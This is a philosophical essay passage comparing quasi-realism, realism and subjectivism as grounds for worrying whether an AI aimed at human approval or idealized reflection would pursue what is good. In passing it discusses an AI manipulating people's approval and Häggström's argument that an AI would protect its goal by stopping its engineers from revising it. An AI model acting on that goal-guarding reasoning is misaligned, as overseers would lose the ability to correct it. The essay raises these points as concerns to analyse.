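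Ingram (2015), in *I Can't Relax! You're Driving Me Quasi!*, argues that the realist can state how her view differs. The realist means her claims about independence metaphysically, and defends them with metaphysical arguments rather than with reasons for treating dogs well. Blackburn denied on expressivist grounds that the claim about independence has any such external meaning. He accepted that it would have one if realism were true, because the wrongness of cruelty would then be a state of affairs and we could ask what it depends on. So the realist can reply by arguing against expressivism, as she always has. Ingram limits this reply to Blackburn's early work, since quasi-realists such as Gibbard can say that the robust realist's claim is false rather than that it makes no sense.

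Dworkin's challenge is more fundamental, because he rejected any standpoint outside morality. He reasoned that if there are moral properties in the universe, then some acts really are unjust or some people really are good, so the claim that there are moral properties is itself a moral claim. Ingram replies that one claim can imply another of a different kind. For example, "God created the universe in seven days" is a theological claim, even though it implies that naturalism is false.

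If Ingram is right, the realist and the quasi-realist can both accept the moral claim that kindness would be good even if nobody approved of it, but the realist can also make a metaphysical claim that the quasi-realist rejects. Ingram argues only that the realist can make this further claim, not that it is true.

### Copying the quasi-realist

The quasi-realist may be able to accept even the realist's claim that reality determines which moral judgments are correct. Streumer (2025), in *Quasi-Realism for Realists*, suggests that she can interpret this claim as expressing approval of forming one's attitudes in response to the facts. She can interpret and accept whatever the realist says next in the same way. Streumer thinks that anyone who did this with every realist claim would come to believe robust realism, though he doesn't take this to show that quasi-realism is false.

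Streumer's main argument is that other philosophers can use the same method. Reductive realists hold that wrongness is a property we can describe in non-moral terms. Streumer starts with the version of this view that seems least able to allow that wrongness is independent of our attitudes, a form of subjectivism on which "wrong" refers to the property of being disapproved of by the speaker.

The reductive realist can allow for independence by treating "would still have been wrong if we had not thought so" as a single phrase with its own meaning. She says it refers to the property of being something the speaker disapproves of people doing, even in circumstances where the speaker wouldn't disapprove. If she has the attitude that Blackburn expresses about kicking dogs, kicking dogs has this property, and she can truly say that it would still have been wrong. The phrase's meaning doesn't match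 its structure, which may seem suspicious. Streumer answers that reductive realists already accept such mismatches, since "is wrong" doesn't look like a phrase about disapproval either.

She also has to account for disagreement. Suppose Fred disapproves of lying and Susan doesn't. If "wrong" picks out what the person judging disapproves of, Fred's judgment that lying is wrong and Susan's denial are both true. Streumer therefore ties the property to the person who assesses the judgment. When Fred assesses the two judgments, his own is true and Susan's is false, and when Susan assesses them, the reverse holds. Neither of them will call both judgments true, and neither will a quasi-realist.

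Streumer then imagines two communities that are alike except that quasi-realism is true of one and this sort of reductive realism is true of the other. He asks how you could tell which one you lived in. People in both have the same attitudes, accept the same moral sentences and think that lying would be wrong whatever they thought of it. If you asked whether lying is wrong because they disapprove of it, both would say no, and might add that it is wrong because it undermines trust. The reductive realists can say this because, on their view, being wrong just is being disapproved of, so being disapproved of can't be one of the things that make lying wrong. You could look for a difference in how strongly moral judgments move people to act, but Streumer expects any difference to be too small to notice. If you asked people how their moral words work, most wouldn't understand the question, and the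 philosophers in both communities would disagree with each other.

Streumer concludes that the difference between these two views may not be philosophically important and that we could leave it to linguists, but he doesn't mean the difference between quasi-realism and robust realism. A robust realist would find the same thing missing from both communities. She thinks that if Fred's judgment is true from his standpoint, Susan's can't be true from hers. Streumer thinks neither of the other views rules out both judgments being true in this way, although both views make this very hard to notice from inside a moral outlook.

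A quasi-realist may not accept this description of her view. As in Schroeder's reply to Peacocke, she can say that Susan's judgment is "true from where Susan stands" only in the sense that Susan thinks it is true. The reductive realist also says what it is for an act to be wrong, which the quasi-realist does not. Jenkins pressed quasi-realists on this question, and the reductive realist's answer, that we disapprove of the act, is the one they were trying to avoid.

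Streumer ends by saying that robust realists may conclude that something may be wrong with these moves if they can make even this view sound like realism.

### Are we all asking the same question?

Björnsson looks for a difference that would matter to people trying to work out what is right. He asks when there could be what he calls a moral science, in which people collaborate to accumulate correct answers to the moral questions they share. Dreier's contrast doesn't help here, because it isn't clear why the investigators should care how philosophers explain their beliefs.

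Björnsson starts from the fact that judging has a goal. Someone trying to work out whether Brussels is the capital of Belgium succeeds if her answer meets the standard she is trying to meet. Björnsson calls a judgment that succeeds in this way internally correct. Everyone who judges whether Brussels is the capital is trying to meet the same standard, so if "yes" is internally correct for one person, it is for everybody. Judging whether Marmite is tasty is different, because each of us goes by our own palate.

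Björnsson calls a view absolutist if it holds that people who ask whether an act is wrong are all trying to meet the same standard, as people who ask what the capital of Belgium is are. Realists usually hold such a view. Expressivists leave this open, and Björnsson thinks their theories suggest that people are often trying to meet different standards. Ben can say that Ann is mistaken about dogs, but he is applying his own standard, and Ann may have judged correctly by the standard she was trying to meet.

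A quasi-realist will object that two people who wonder whether kicking dogs is wrong are trying to find out the same thing. Björnsson answers with an example. Laura and Liz are in different parts of London, and each wonders whether Regent's Park is nearby. We can describe their questions in the same words, but "yes" may be right for Laura and wrong for Liz. The quasi-realist might also say that moral talk exists to coordinate our attitudes, so everyone has the same goal. Björnsson replies that people want to coordinate in ways that benefit them, and with partners they choose.

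Björnsson worries more about cases in which nothing settles what standard a person is trying to meet, because her criteria conflict or change with the situation. It might then be up to us whether to treat everyone as sharing a goal, and a quasi-realist could choose to do so because it helps people cooperate. Björnsson suggests that the realist's claim should then be about what best explains what people are doing, apart from any such practical interest. He admits that explanation and practical interest may be hard to separate.

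This is a useful way to distinguish the two views, but it isn't quite the same as asking whether goodness depends on our approval. If all human beings happened to judge by one standard, they could have a human moral science, even if that standard was a product of their psychology. Yudkowsky's fixed question would allow for such a science. A robust realist would still ask whether the standard was the right one.

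### A machine that detects moral facts

Some realists might expect a machine to serve as an instrument in a moral science. *Meta-ethics and AI* describes Klincewicz and Frank's contrast between realist and anti-realist views of a machine that gives moral advice. For a realist, the machine is a "moral microscope" that detects objective facts about right and wrong. For an anti-realist, the moral claims it works with express human attitudes or conventions. Klincewicz and Frank see a risk of bias in both cases, since the realist's machine may present a prejudice as a fact and the anti-realist's may preserve it as an attitude.

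If someone points the microscope at a farm, it might measure stress hormones, track how the animals move, and report that they are in pain and then that the farm is treating them wrongly. The quasi-realist will agree that the machine has detected pain, much as a thermometer detects heat, but she will ask how it got from the pain to the wrongness. On her account, its designers, or the human judgments they trained it on, must have given it a standard that counts the pain against the farm. The machine applies that standard to the pain it detects and has no separate sensor for wrongness.

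She can still say that the machine detects wrongness, in the same minimal sense in which she says that people do. She means that it picks up the things that make acts wrong and gives the right verdict on them, so she is partly praising its standard. Ann, who doesn't mind the pain, would say that the same machine detects pain and mislabels it.

How far realists disagree with the quasi-realist depends on what they think wrongness is. A realist who identifies wrongness with a natural property, such as reducing happiness, can take the microscope literally. The quasi-realist will agree that the machine detects whether an act reduces happiness, but she may doubt that this is all that matters. Robust realists can't take it so literally, because they think the sciences can't investigate moral properties. Like the quasi-realist's, their machine would have to measure things like pain and then apply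 a moral principle. They and the quasi-realist could build the same machine and disagree only about what it is for the principle to be correct.

Both would also test it on cases they were sure about, and would reject it if it indicated that kicking dogs was fine. Anyone can check a thermometer in melting ice, whatever they believe about heat, but there is no sample of wrongness that Ann and Ben would both accept.

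Suppose the machine passes these tests and then reports that keeping bees is seriously wrong. If it can show that bees suffer badly in hives, realists and quasi-realists may both change their minds. If it gives no reason, either might still take the report seriously because the machine has been right before, just as Ridge would take the word of a moral saint.

If a machine reported that suffering is good and kindness worthless, the robust realist and the quasi-realist would both think it was broken. But the robust realist would have to admit that it could be the only thing on earth that detects moral reality correctly, while the quasi-realist would think it just applies a standard she rejects.

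Suppose Ann's country and Ben's each build a machine, and the two machines give opposite verdicts on kicking dogs. The realist and the quasi-realist agree that at least one verdict is mistaken. A realist of Björnsson's absolutist sort will add that at least one machine has failed at the task both teams set. A quasi-realist can allow that each machine does exactly what its makers meant it to do. In that case better sensors won't make the verdicts match, and the two countries will have to argue about whether a dog's pain matters.

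## Which forms of the worry about approval can a quasi-realist keep?

People who worry that an AI aimed at human approval would miss what is good may have different failures in mind. The AI might change what people approve of, or deceive them about what they are getting. Or it might work out what people would approve of after long reflection, and the result might still be terrible. A quasi-realist can share some of these worries more easily than others.

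Nobody seems to have applied quasi-realism directly to such an AI. *Meta-ethics and AI* instead uses it to show that even people who deny robust moral truths can allow that a machine reasons morally. The verdicts below on particular cases therefore extend what Blackburn and others have written about examples like kicking dogs, and those philosophers might not accept all the verdicts. Extending their work this way means treating the worry as a first-order moral claim, as Köhler treats quasi-realism itself.

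### Approval that the AI has altered

Yudkowsky's programmer wants iron atoms only because an AI made him want them. The quasi-realist can say that the iron still isn't good. In saying so, she expresses concern for the things the iron replaced and opposes any way of judging that counts the programmer's new desire in the iron's favour regardless of how he acquired it. She needn't oppose every change an AI might make to people's attitudes, since a good tutoring program might teach a child to love reading. She has to ask whether each change is for the better, and her answer will be a moral judgment.

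A subjectivist can object to the rewiring before it happens, because people now disapprove of it. But once everybody approves of iron, on her view they speak truly when they call a world full of it good, so she can't say they have ended up with the wrong thing.

On an idealized response-dependent view, what is good depends on what people would approve of if they were better informed and more reflective, so the verdict depends on whom the theorist idealizes. If she starts from the altered programmer, the iron still comes out good, because he doesn't lack information. If she starts from the programmer before the rewiring, she needs a reason not to count the rewiring as an improvement. Carlsmith (2021) finds views of this kind attractive, but notes in *On the limits of idealized values* that enough rewiring could turn any of us into someone who wants to maximise suffering or eat bricks.

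One test for telling manipulation from insight is whether the method would have worked whatever the message. If an orator can convince you of anything, it counts for little that he has convinced you of this. Carlsmith thinks the test misses some manipulation, since a harmful message might work because of its content. He thinks it would also wrongly count some innocent influences as manipulation, since people grow attached to their home towns wherever they grow up. He adds that people often justify the test by saying that such methods don't reliably lead to the truth, and that someone who thinks there is no independent truth about value can't give this reason. The quasi-realist can give it, because she can say that an orator who could just as easily have made her approve of cruelty hasn't drawn her attention to anything that makes his cause good.

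### Approval based on false appearances

Carlsmith imagines a man called Alfred who wants his new puppy, Doggo, to be happy. Doggo is really a simple robot without consciousness, built by aliens, and Alfred would stop caring about its happiness if he knew.

All four theorists can say that something has gone wrong here. The quasi-realist cares about the happiness of puppies, believes there is no puppy, and thinks people should judge such things based on the facts. The realist agrees. On the response-dependent view, Alfred's approval doesn't count because he would withdraw it if he were better informed. Even the subjectivist can point out that Alfred approves of a puppy's being happy, and there is no happy puppy. Her position is weaker if she looks only at whether Alfred approves of the scene in front of him, because he does.

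Alfred is only mistaken about how to get what he wants. Carlsmith lists seven other people whose approval seems to need correcting, and none of them fits this description as well. Betty is passionate about a cause, but would drop it if she realised she was trying to impress a friend. Harriet wants a colleague to suffer and wishes she didn't. An AI could know everything about Harriet and still need to decide which of her two desires to follow. So designers who want to correct people's approval need more than accurate information, and many propose a process of reflection.

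### Approval after a process we now endorse

The best-known proposal is Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* describes it, roughly, as doing what people would want if they knew everything the AI knew, thought as fast as it did, considered all the arguments, and knew and controlled themselves better. The AI acts only where most people, extrapolated in this way, would want the same things. They might all want to avoid being turned into paperclips, for example, but disagree about the best pizza toppings. A post called *Alignment* proposes something simpler, giving a capable language model the goal of doing what some particular person from before superintelligent AI existed would have wanted after careful thought.

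Suppose people endorse one of these processes. Carlsmith imagines it turning him into "galaxy Joe", a version of himself with full information and a brain the size of a galaxy. Galaxy Joe's ideal world consists of light bouncing between tiny mirror-like machines. This world probably isn't conscious, and galaxy Joe can explain its appeal only by comparing it to abstract jazz. When Carlsmith suggests a world of happy puppies instead, galaxy Joe says this would be a ridiculously severe mistake.

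The quasi-realist can endorse revising her attitudes through information and careful thought and still worry about the result. Her approval of this process gives her some trust in whatever it leads to. But she also cares about puppies and people, and she hasn't agreed to give up that concern if the process leads her away from it. Many of us similarly support juries while believing that they sometimes convict innocent people.

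She can, to some extent, trust guidance she doesn't understand, just as a patient may follow a doctor's advice without understanding the reasons for it. Carlsmith describes how such trust might fade. He would readily listen to a "ghost" of himself that was hardly cleverer than he is but could travel anywhere in space and time and see how other people live. If the ghost built a civilization of ghosts whose concerns became more and more alien, he would be less and less sure that they were still good guides.

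Someone who holds a response-dependent view can't take this attitude if, on her theory, the result is good because this process led to it. She can worry only that the engineers chose a different process or ran it badly. Subjectivists can say that people now disapprove of galaxy Joe's world and that this conflicts with their approval of the process, but not that either attitude is mistaken.

Carlsmith distinguishes internalist realists, who think idealized people would always come to value what is really valuable, from externalist realists, who think they might not. Externalists can therefore worry about an ideal process even if every step of it goes perfectly, a worry internalists need not share.

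### Approval after every genuine improvement

Suppose that people would still approve of something after every improvement in them. A quasi-realist who follows Blackburn then has no reason left to worry that it is bad, because if it were, giving up their approval of it would be an improvement. A realist will agree if improvement includes coming to see the moral truth. Someone with a response-dependent view will also agree, but she thinks the improved people's approval makes the thing good, which the quasi-realist denies.

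Turning this agreement into an objective would mean telling an AI to do whatever people would approve of after every genuine improvement. The AI couldn't follow this instruction until something settled which changes count as improvements. Its designers could list some, such as more information, more time to think, more imagination and greater sensitivity. But Blackburn's principle doesn't apply to this list, because a false view might well survive more information and more time. If Beddor is right about doubt, Ava can even suspect that her own view about eating meat is a false view of this kind.

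The designers could instead leave the phrase "genuine improvement" as it stands and let the AI interpret it. The AI would then apply whatever standard of improvement it had acquired in training, and people would have to ask whether that standard was good. "Genuine improvement" guarantees a good result only because it already means a change for the better, so replacing it with a description of a process removes the guarantee. This argument goes beyond anything Blackburn says about AI, but it resembles G. E. Moore's "open question" argument, which holds that whatever natural features a thing has, we can still sensibly ask whether it is good. *Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles* (2019) makes a related point about machines that learn by observing people. They can learn what people value, but this is a fact about people and doesn't yield an ethical principle.

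Some items on the list look so obviously like improvements that the moral judgment is easy to miss. Loeb (1995) describes a common intuition that our fully informed motivations are better than our uninformed ones. Carlsmith's examples raise doubts about this. He imagines a novel that contains no falsehoods or logical errors but regularly turns its readers into egoists. An altruist who hears about the novel might consider its effect brainwashing, though she would think it insight if she read the book. He also imagines machines so blissful that people who spend time in them come to think bliss the highest good. Full information might include both the novel and the machines, and we would have to rely on our views about egoism and pleasure to say whether someone who had tried them had improved.

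Carlsmith considers whether we could choose the process of reflection without relying on such views. "Full information" seems the most neutral choice, but people might end up with different values if they learned the same things in a different order, and information alone doesn't determine how to weigh a simple theory against a strong intuition. We might use each person's own opinion of how she should reflect, but people are often torn about this, and some would choose a process that settled their beliefs early and kept them ignorant. Asking how people would want to reflect if they were already idealized is circular, like using the best voting procedure to vote on which voting procedure is best. Carlsmith also concludes that people's approval of the process afterwards is too easy to secure to be enough, since somebody brainwashed into wanting only paperclips might well regard the brainwashing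 as the moment she saw the light.

Adding more checks doesn't help him. If ten copies of a person thought for a thousand years, and ten more copies checked each step, he would still wonder why there weren't a hundred copies, or another layer of checks. This is a serious problem for anyone who thinks the process makes things good, because then the result of some particular process has to be final. It is less serious for the quasi-realist, who can choose a process because it seems good enough and still reject its result if the result seems bad.

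Perhaps most reasonable processes would lead to roughly the same values. Carlsmith, for example, thinks few of his plausible idealized selves would want to eat bricks. A quasi-realist who thought well of the processes could take such agreement as evidence that the values were good, but not as proof, since processes that share a fault may lead to the same mistake.

### Approval that no standard of ours could correct

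A realist can go further and worry that every standard we have is mistaken, so that no improvement we could recognise would bring us closer to what is good. In a discussion of *Alienation and meta-ethics*, a commenter considers a case in which helium is what matters, but somebody who understands everything about reality is "cut off" from seeing what is good about it. The commenter finds the case weird but thinks an externalist realist can make some sense of it.

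The quasi-realist can say that helium might matter, but since nothing she values gives her a reason to care about helium, she expresses at most a lack of complete certainty that it doesn't. Subjectivists and holders of response-dependent views can't express even this doubt, because on their views there is nothing that all our actual or idealized approvals could miss.

The realist can also worry that value might lie beyond even our idealized attitudes, but this worry gives her little more to do. Carlsmith remarks in a reply to a reader that careful reflection would still be our best attempt at finding such value. A realist who feared she was cut off from the value of helium would have no more reason to make helium than to make anything else.

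| What people approve of | Quasi-realist | Subjectivist | Idealized response-dependent view | Realist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Something the AI made them approve of | Can worry: she cares about what they have lost and won't treat their new approval as a guide | Can object beforehand, but not to the result once people approve of it | Can worry if she starts from people as they were | Can worry |
| Something that isn't what it appears to be | Can worry: she cares about the real thing and wants people to judge by the facts | Can worry if people approve of what they think they are getting | Can worry | Can worry |
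| The result of a process we now endorse | Can worry: she trusts the process but still cares about what it might discard | Can say only that people now disapprove of the result | Can't worry if this is the process her theory names | An externalist can worry; an internalist need not if the process is ideal |
| What they would approve of after every genuine improvement | Has nothing left to worry about | Gives this approval no weight unless people already have it | Has nothing left to worry about, because this approval makes things good | Has nothing left to worry about if improvement includes seeing the moral truth |
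| Something bad in a way that none of our standards could reveal | Can express only a lack of complete certainty | Can't state the worry | Can't state the worry | An externalist can worry |

The subjectivist in the table doesn't use any quasi-realist moves. If Streumer is right that reductive realists can copy those moves, a subjectivist who did so could say nearly everything in the quasi-realist's column.

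### Is the worry only loyalty to our present attitudes?

Someone may grant the quasi-realist her column and still think that she is merely attached to the attitudes she happens to have. The blogger nostalgebraist compares people like her to a man who says he would wave a different flag if he had been born in another country, and who then goes to war and kills for his own. The man has no argument to offer his enemies. He compares what he defends to a jewel that has no visible value and counts as a jewel only because it is in the jewel box.

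*Response to nostalgebraist*, a post by another blogger, quotes this passage at length and accepts the description. Its author says that a born sadist would value pain, that he wasn't born one, and that he will hold on to his own values. He can't see why he would want to give up the things he cares about most. This answer is consistent, but a quasi-realist doesn't need to concede so much.

In a dialogue by Blackburn, the realist thinks that people first recognise the wrongness of an atrocity and only then feel horror at it. The quasi-realist says this adds "a fifth wheel". She and her expressivist friend are horrified directly by what people did to the victims. So she cares about the victims rather than her own horror.

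An example can separate these two kinds of care. Suppose an AI offers to either leave Ben's love of dogs as it is and make every dog miserable, or make him indifferent to dogs and ensure that they all live well. He would choose the first if he were attached mainly to his attitudes, but if he cares about dogs, he has a strong reason to choose the second, though he may be sorry to lose his affection for them. Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician who writes about AI risk, tells a similar story about an AI that wants only paperclips. A more powerful AI threatens to destroy it unless it adopts the goal of preserving ecosystems, and offers to maintain a heap of 10<sup>17</sup> paperclips if it agrees. The AI gives up its goal because doing so will lead to more paperclips.

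A quasi-realist can keep the worry that what we care about depends on accidents of birth. If Ben had grown up like Ann, he wouldn't have cared about dogs, and nothing he says about their pain is certain to move her. But Ben can show Ann the pain, whereas the soldier in the comparison can't point to anything about his own flag that his enemy's flag lacks. Some people want more than this. *Subjectivism and moral authority*, another of Carlsmith's essays, explores the feeling that views leave out morality's authority when they base what we should do on what we happen to care about. Blackburn thinks this feeling is a remnant of religion and that people are frightened of having to choose how to live. When his realist asks who is to say that one person is right and another wrong, his quasi-realist answers, "we are!" Blackburn's account may explain why people want a higher authority, but it won't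 satisfy them.

Some people draw a stronger conclusion about AI. The post *If realism is false, nothing matters* is about whether everyone's death would be bad if realism were false. In the discussion under it, one participant holds that some forms of anti-realism fail to capture things really mattering. Müller and Cannon raised a related objection in a 2021 paper on the risk of human extinction from AI. They suggested that people who warn about this risk but aren't moral realists can only mean that there is a risk "in my ethics", that the outcome may be good in someone else's ethics, and that there is no way to discuss who is right.

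Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, calls this "a pretty bad straw man". Although he is very sceptical of moral realism, he discusses the merits of ethical positions almost every day. He cites a podcast in which Blackburn said that realists often do little more than thump the table and insist that it is *true* that you mustn't stomp babies. Blackburn added that he was just as certain of it. On this view, a person can call human extinction a catastrophe without adding "in my ethics", and will think anyone who welcomes it is wrong.

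Häggström thinks realism could also affect the risk through what he calls the "Moral Realism Tall Order". This is the combined claim that there is an objective morality, that any sufficiently intelligent agent can discover it, and that any agent who discovers it will act on it. If this were true, an AI that wanted only paperclips would change its mind when it became intelligent enough. Humanity still might not survive, because if the true morality required as much pleasure as possible, the AI might replace us with matter arranged to feel more of it. Häggström doubts the Tall Order but gives it some probability, so he thinks it lowers the risk without removing it.

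Whether it would be bad for an AI to kill everyone is a different question from what an AI would do, and Häggström answers it without relying on realism. However, he doesn't always write like a quasi-realist. He imagines an AI that cares only about winning at Go, and says that from its perspective it is false that keeping a promise is better than breaking it, other things being equal. A quasi-realist would say that the AI doesn't care about keeping promises, but she wouldn't say that it is false, from the AI's perspective or anyone else's, that keeping them is better. Häggström foresees that a reader may accuse him of assuming subjectivism here, and he turns to moral realism as the alternative. Blackburn's position, which he cites in a footnote, is another alternative.

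### Would it block moral progress?

A quasi-realist judges people whose attitudes have been altered by the attitudes she has now. Had she lived in 1800, she might have judged the abolition of slavery by the attitudes of a slave-owner. If she helps choose an AI's goals, it may look as though she will make her own standards permanent.

A quasi-realist can judge a change by her present standards and still be willing to change them. Those standards include admiration for information, imagination and sympathy, and she can welcome what these lead to before she knows what it is. She also has no reason to treat any of her standards as beyond criticism. Carlsmith notes that if a method of reflection would make you give up something you cherish, you may take this as a reason to question the method. But a person can also come to see that what she cherished depended on somebody else's suffering. Opponents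 of slavery could appeal to the concern many slave-owners already had about suffering in their own families.

The objection is much stronger against a powerful AI whose goal is its engineers' present moral verdicts. Häggström explains that an AI would usually protect its goal, because it would judge any alternative by the goal it has now, and in most situations keeping that goal serves it best. The AI would therefore have a reason to stop anyone, including its engineers, from revising those verdicts. The proposal to follow what a person from before superintelligence would have wanted has some of this problem, though the careful thought it allows for would leave room for some change.

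The quasi-realist can oppose such designs on moral grounds, because she thinks some of her present opinions are probably wrong. She might prefer a commenter's suggestion to Carlsmith that idealization proceed in "little baby steps", with people at each stage approving the next. They would begin with the most urgent improvements, such as removing the risk of extinction, and decide from there how to go on. Carlsmith considers this a reasonable version of the idea.

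A person may approve of each small step and still end up somewhere she would have condemned from the start, a weakness that neither of them discusses at length. An AI could also deliberately change her this way. She could reduce the danger by comparing each result with her starting point as well as with the previous step, and by keeping some way of going back. These precautions would also slow down real improvements, so she has to decide how much delay to accept. No general rule can settle in advance which of two opposing outlooks is the improved one, but realists have no such rule either.

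### What should designers aim at?

Designers may complain that quasi-realism doesn't help them decide what to build. Even if no description of a process can replace "genuine improvement", they still need something to use in its place.

The complaint is correct, but moral realism doesn't supply an objective for an AI either. *The Specification Trap* (2025) notes that if realism is true, designers still have to estimate the moral facts, and realists disagree radically about what those are. Realism by itself gives no method of inferring the correct values from data on human behaviour. The paper also doubts that continually retraining an AI on people's latest preferences can solve the problem, because the AI would still be optimising against whatever record of human values it had at the time.

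A quasi-realist can give more useful advice when she speaks as someone with moral views. For example, an AI should aim for clean water, not for people's approval of their water. Its designers should recognize that any process of reflection they choose might be a bad one, and leave people able to reject its results. A realist could give the same advice in the same words. The quasi-realist's account of moral judgment only removes a reason to think she isn't entitled to give it.

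Some of the advice conflicts. If people reject clean water, an AI that aims at clean water might force it on them. A quasi-realist can think this would be wrong, because people should usually decide such things for themselves, even when they decide badly. She would then want the AI to respect people's choices without assuming those choices are always right.

Designers may also be unsure whether moral realism is true. *A conflict between AI alignment and philosophical competence* argues that we should stay uncertain for now because nobody has solved metaethics. The post *By "metaethics," do you mean something like "a theory of how humans should think about their values?"* includes a warning that an AI built on one metaethical theory could be disastrous if another theory is true. For example, if realism were true, it would be pointless to align an AI with human values.

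Worley (2019), in *Robustness to fundamental uncertainty in AGI alignment*, compares AIs that assume that moral facts exist, that they don't, or that we can't be sure. He thinks it is much worse to trust a design that will fail than to reject one that would have worked, so he argues that designers should make the assumption least likely to mislead them.

In Worley's example, Alice wants to be the only person who eats cake, and Bob wants to be the only person who eats pie. An AI could give each of them what they like. But suppose there are no moral facts, and an AI that assumes there are has adopted the Golden Rule, that you should treat others as you want them to treat you. It might reason that since Alice doesn't want others to eat cake, she shouldn't have any, and likewise with Bob and pie, so both would go without because of a moral fact that doesn't exist. Now suppose the Golden Rule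 is a moral fact, and an AI that assumes there are no moral facts relies on Alice and Bob's shared liking for fairness. It will often act as the Golden Rule requires, but sometimes only by luck. Worley therefore recommends that an AI be unsure whether there are moral facts, since it could then begin with fairness and move towards the Golden Rule if it found evidence for it.

His recommendation is sensible, but a quasi-realist would explain it differently. She thinks there are moral facts in the minimal sense, so it isn't clear which of the three AIs she is supposed to build. *Moral realism and AI alignment* defines realism, roughly, as the claim that moral claims can be true or false, and she accepts that. The problem in the Alice and Bob case is that an AI applies a moral rule so rigidly that two people miss their dessert for no good reason. An AI that denied moral facts could be just as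 rigid about fairness. The advice to keep an open mind makes sense as a warning against moral overconfidence, whichever metaethical theory is true.

Worley also says that designers need not align an AI with "true" values if those values contradict human preferences. He says the question about moral facts matters only because people's values conflict and are hard to infer from their behaviour. A quasi-realist would treat the claim about designers as a moral one, and whether she accepted it would depend on the preferences. She could agree if people preferred pie to cake, but if they preferred cheap meat that depended on great suffering, she would say that an AI that served them perfectly was helping them to do wrong.
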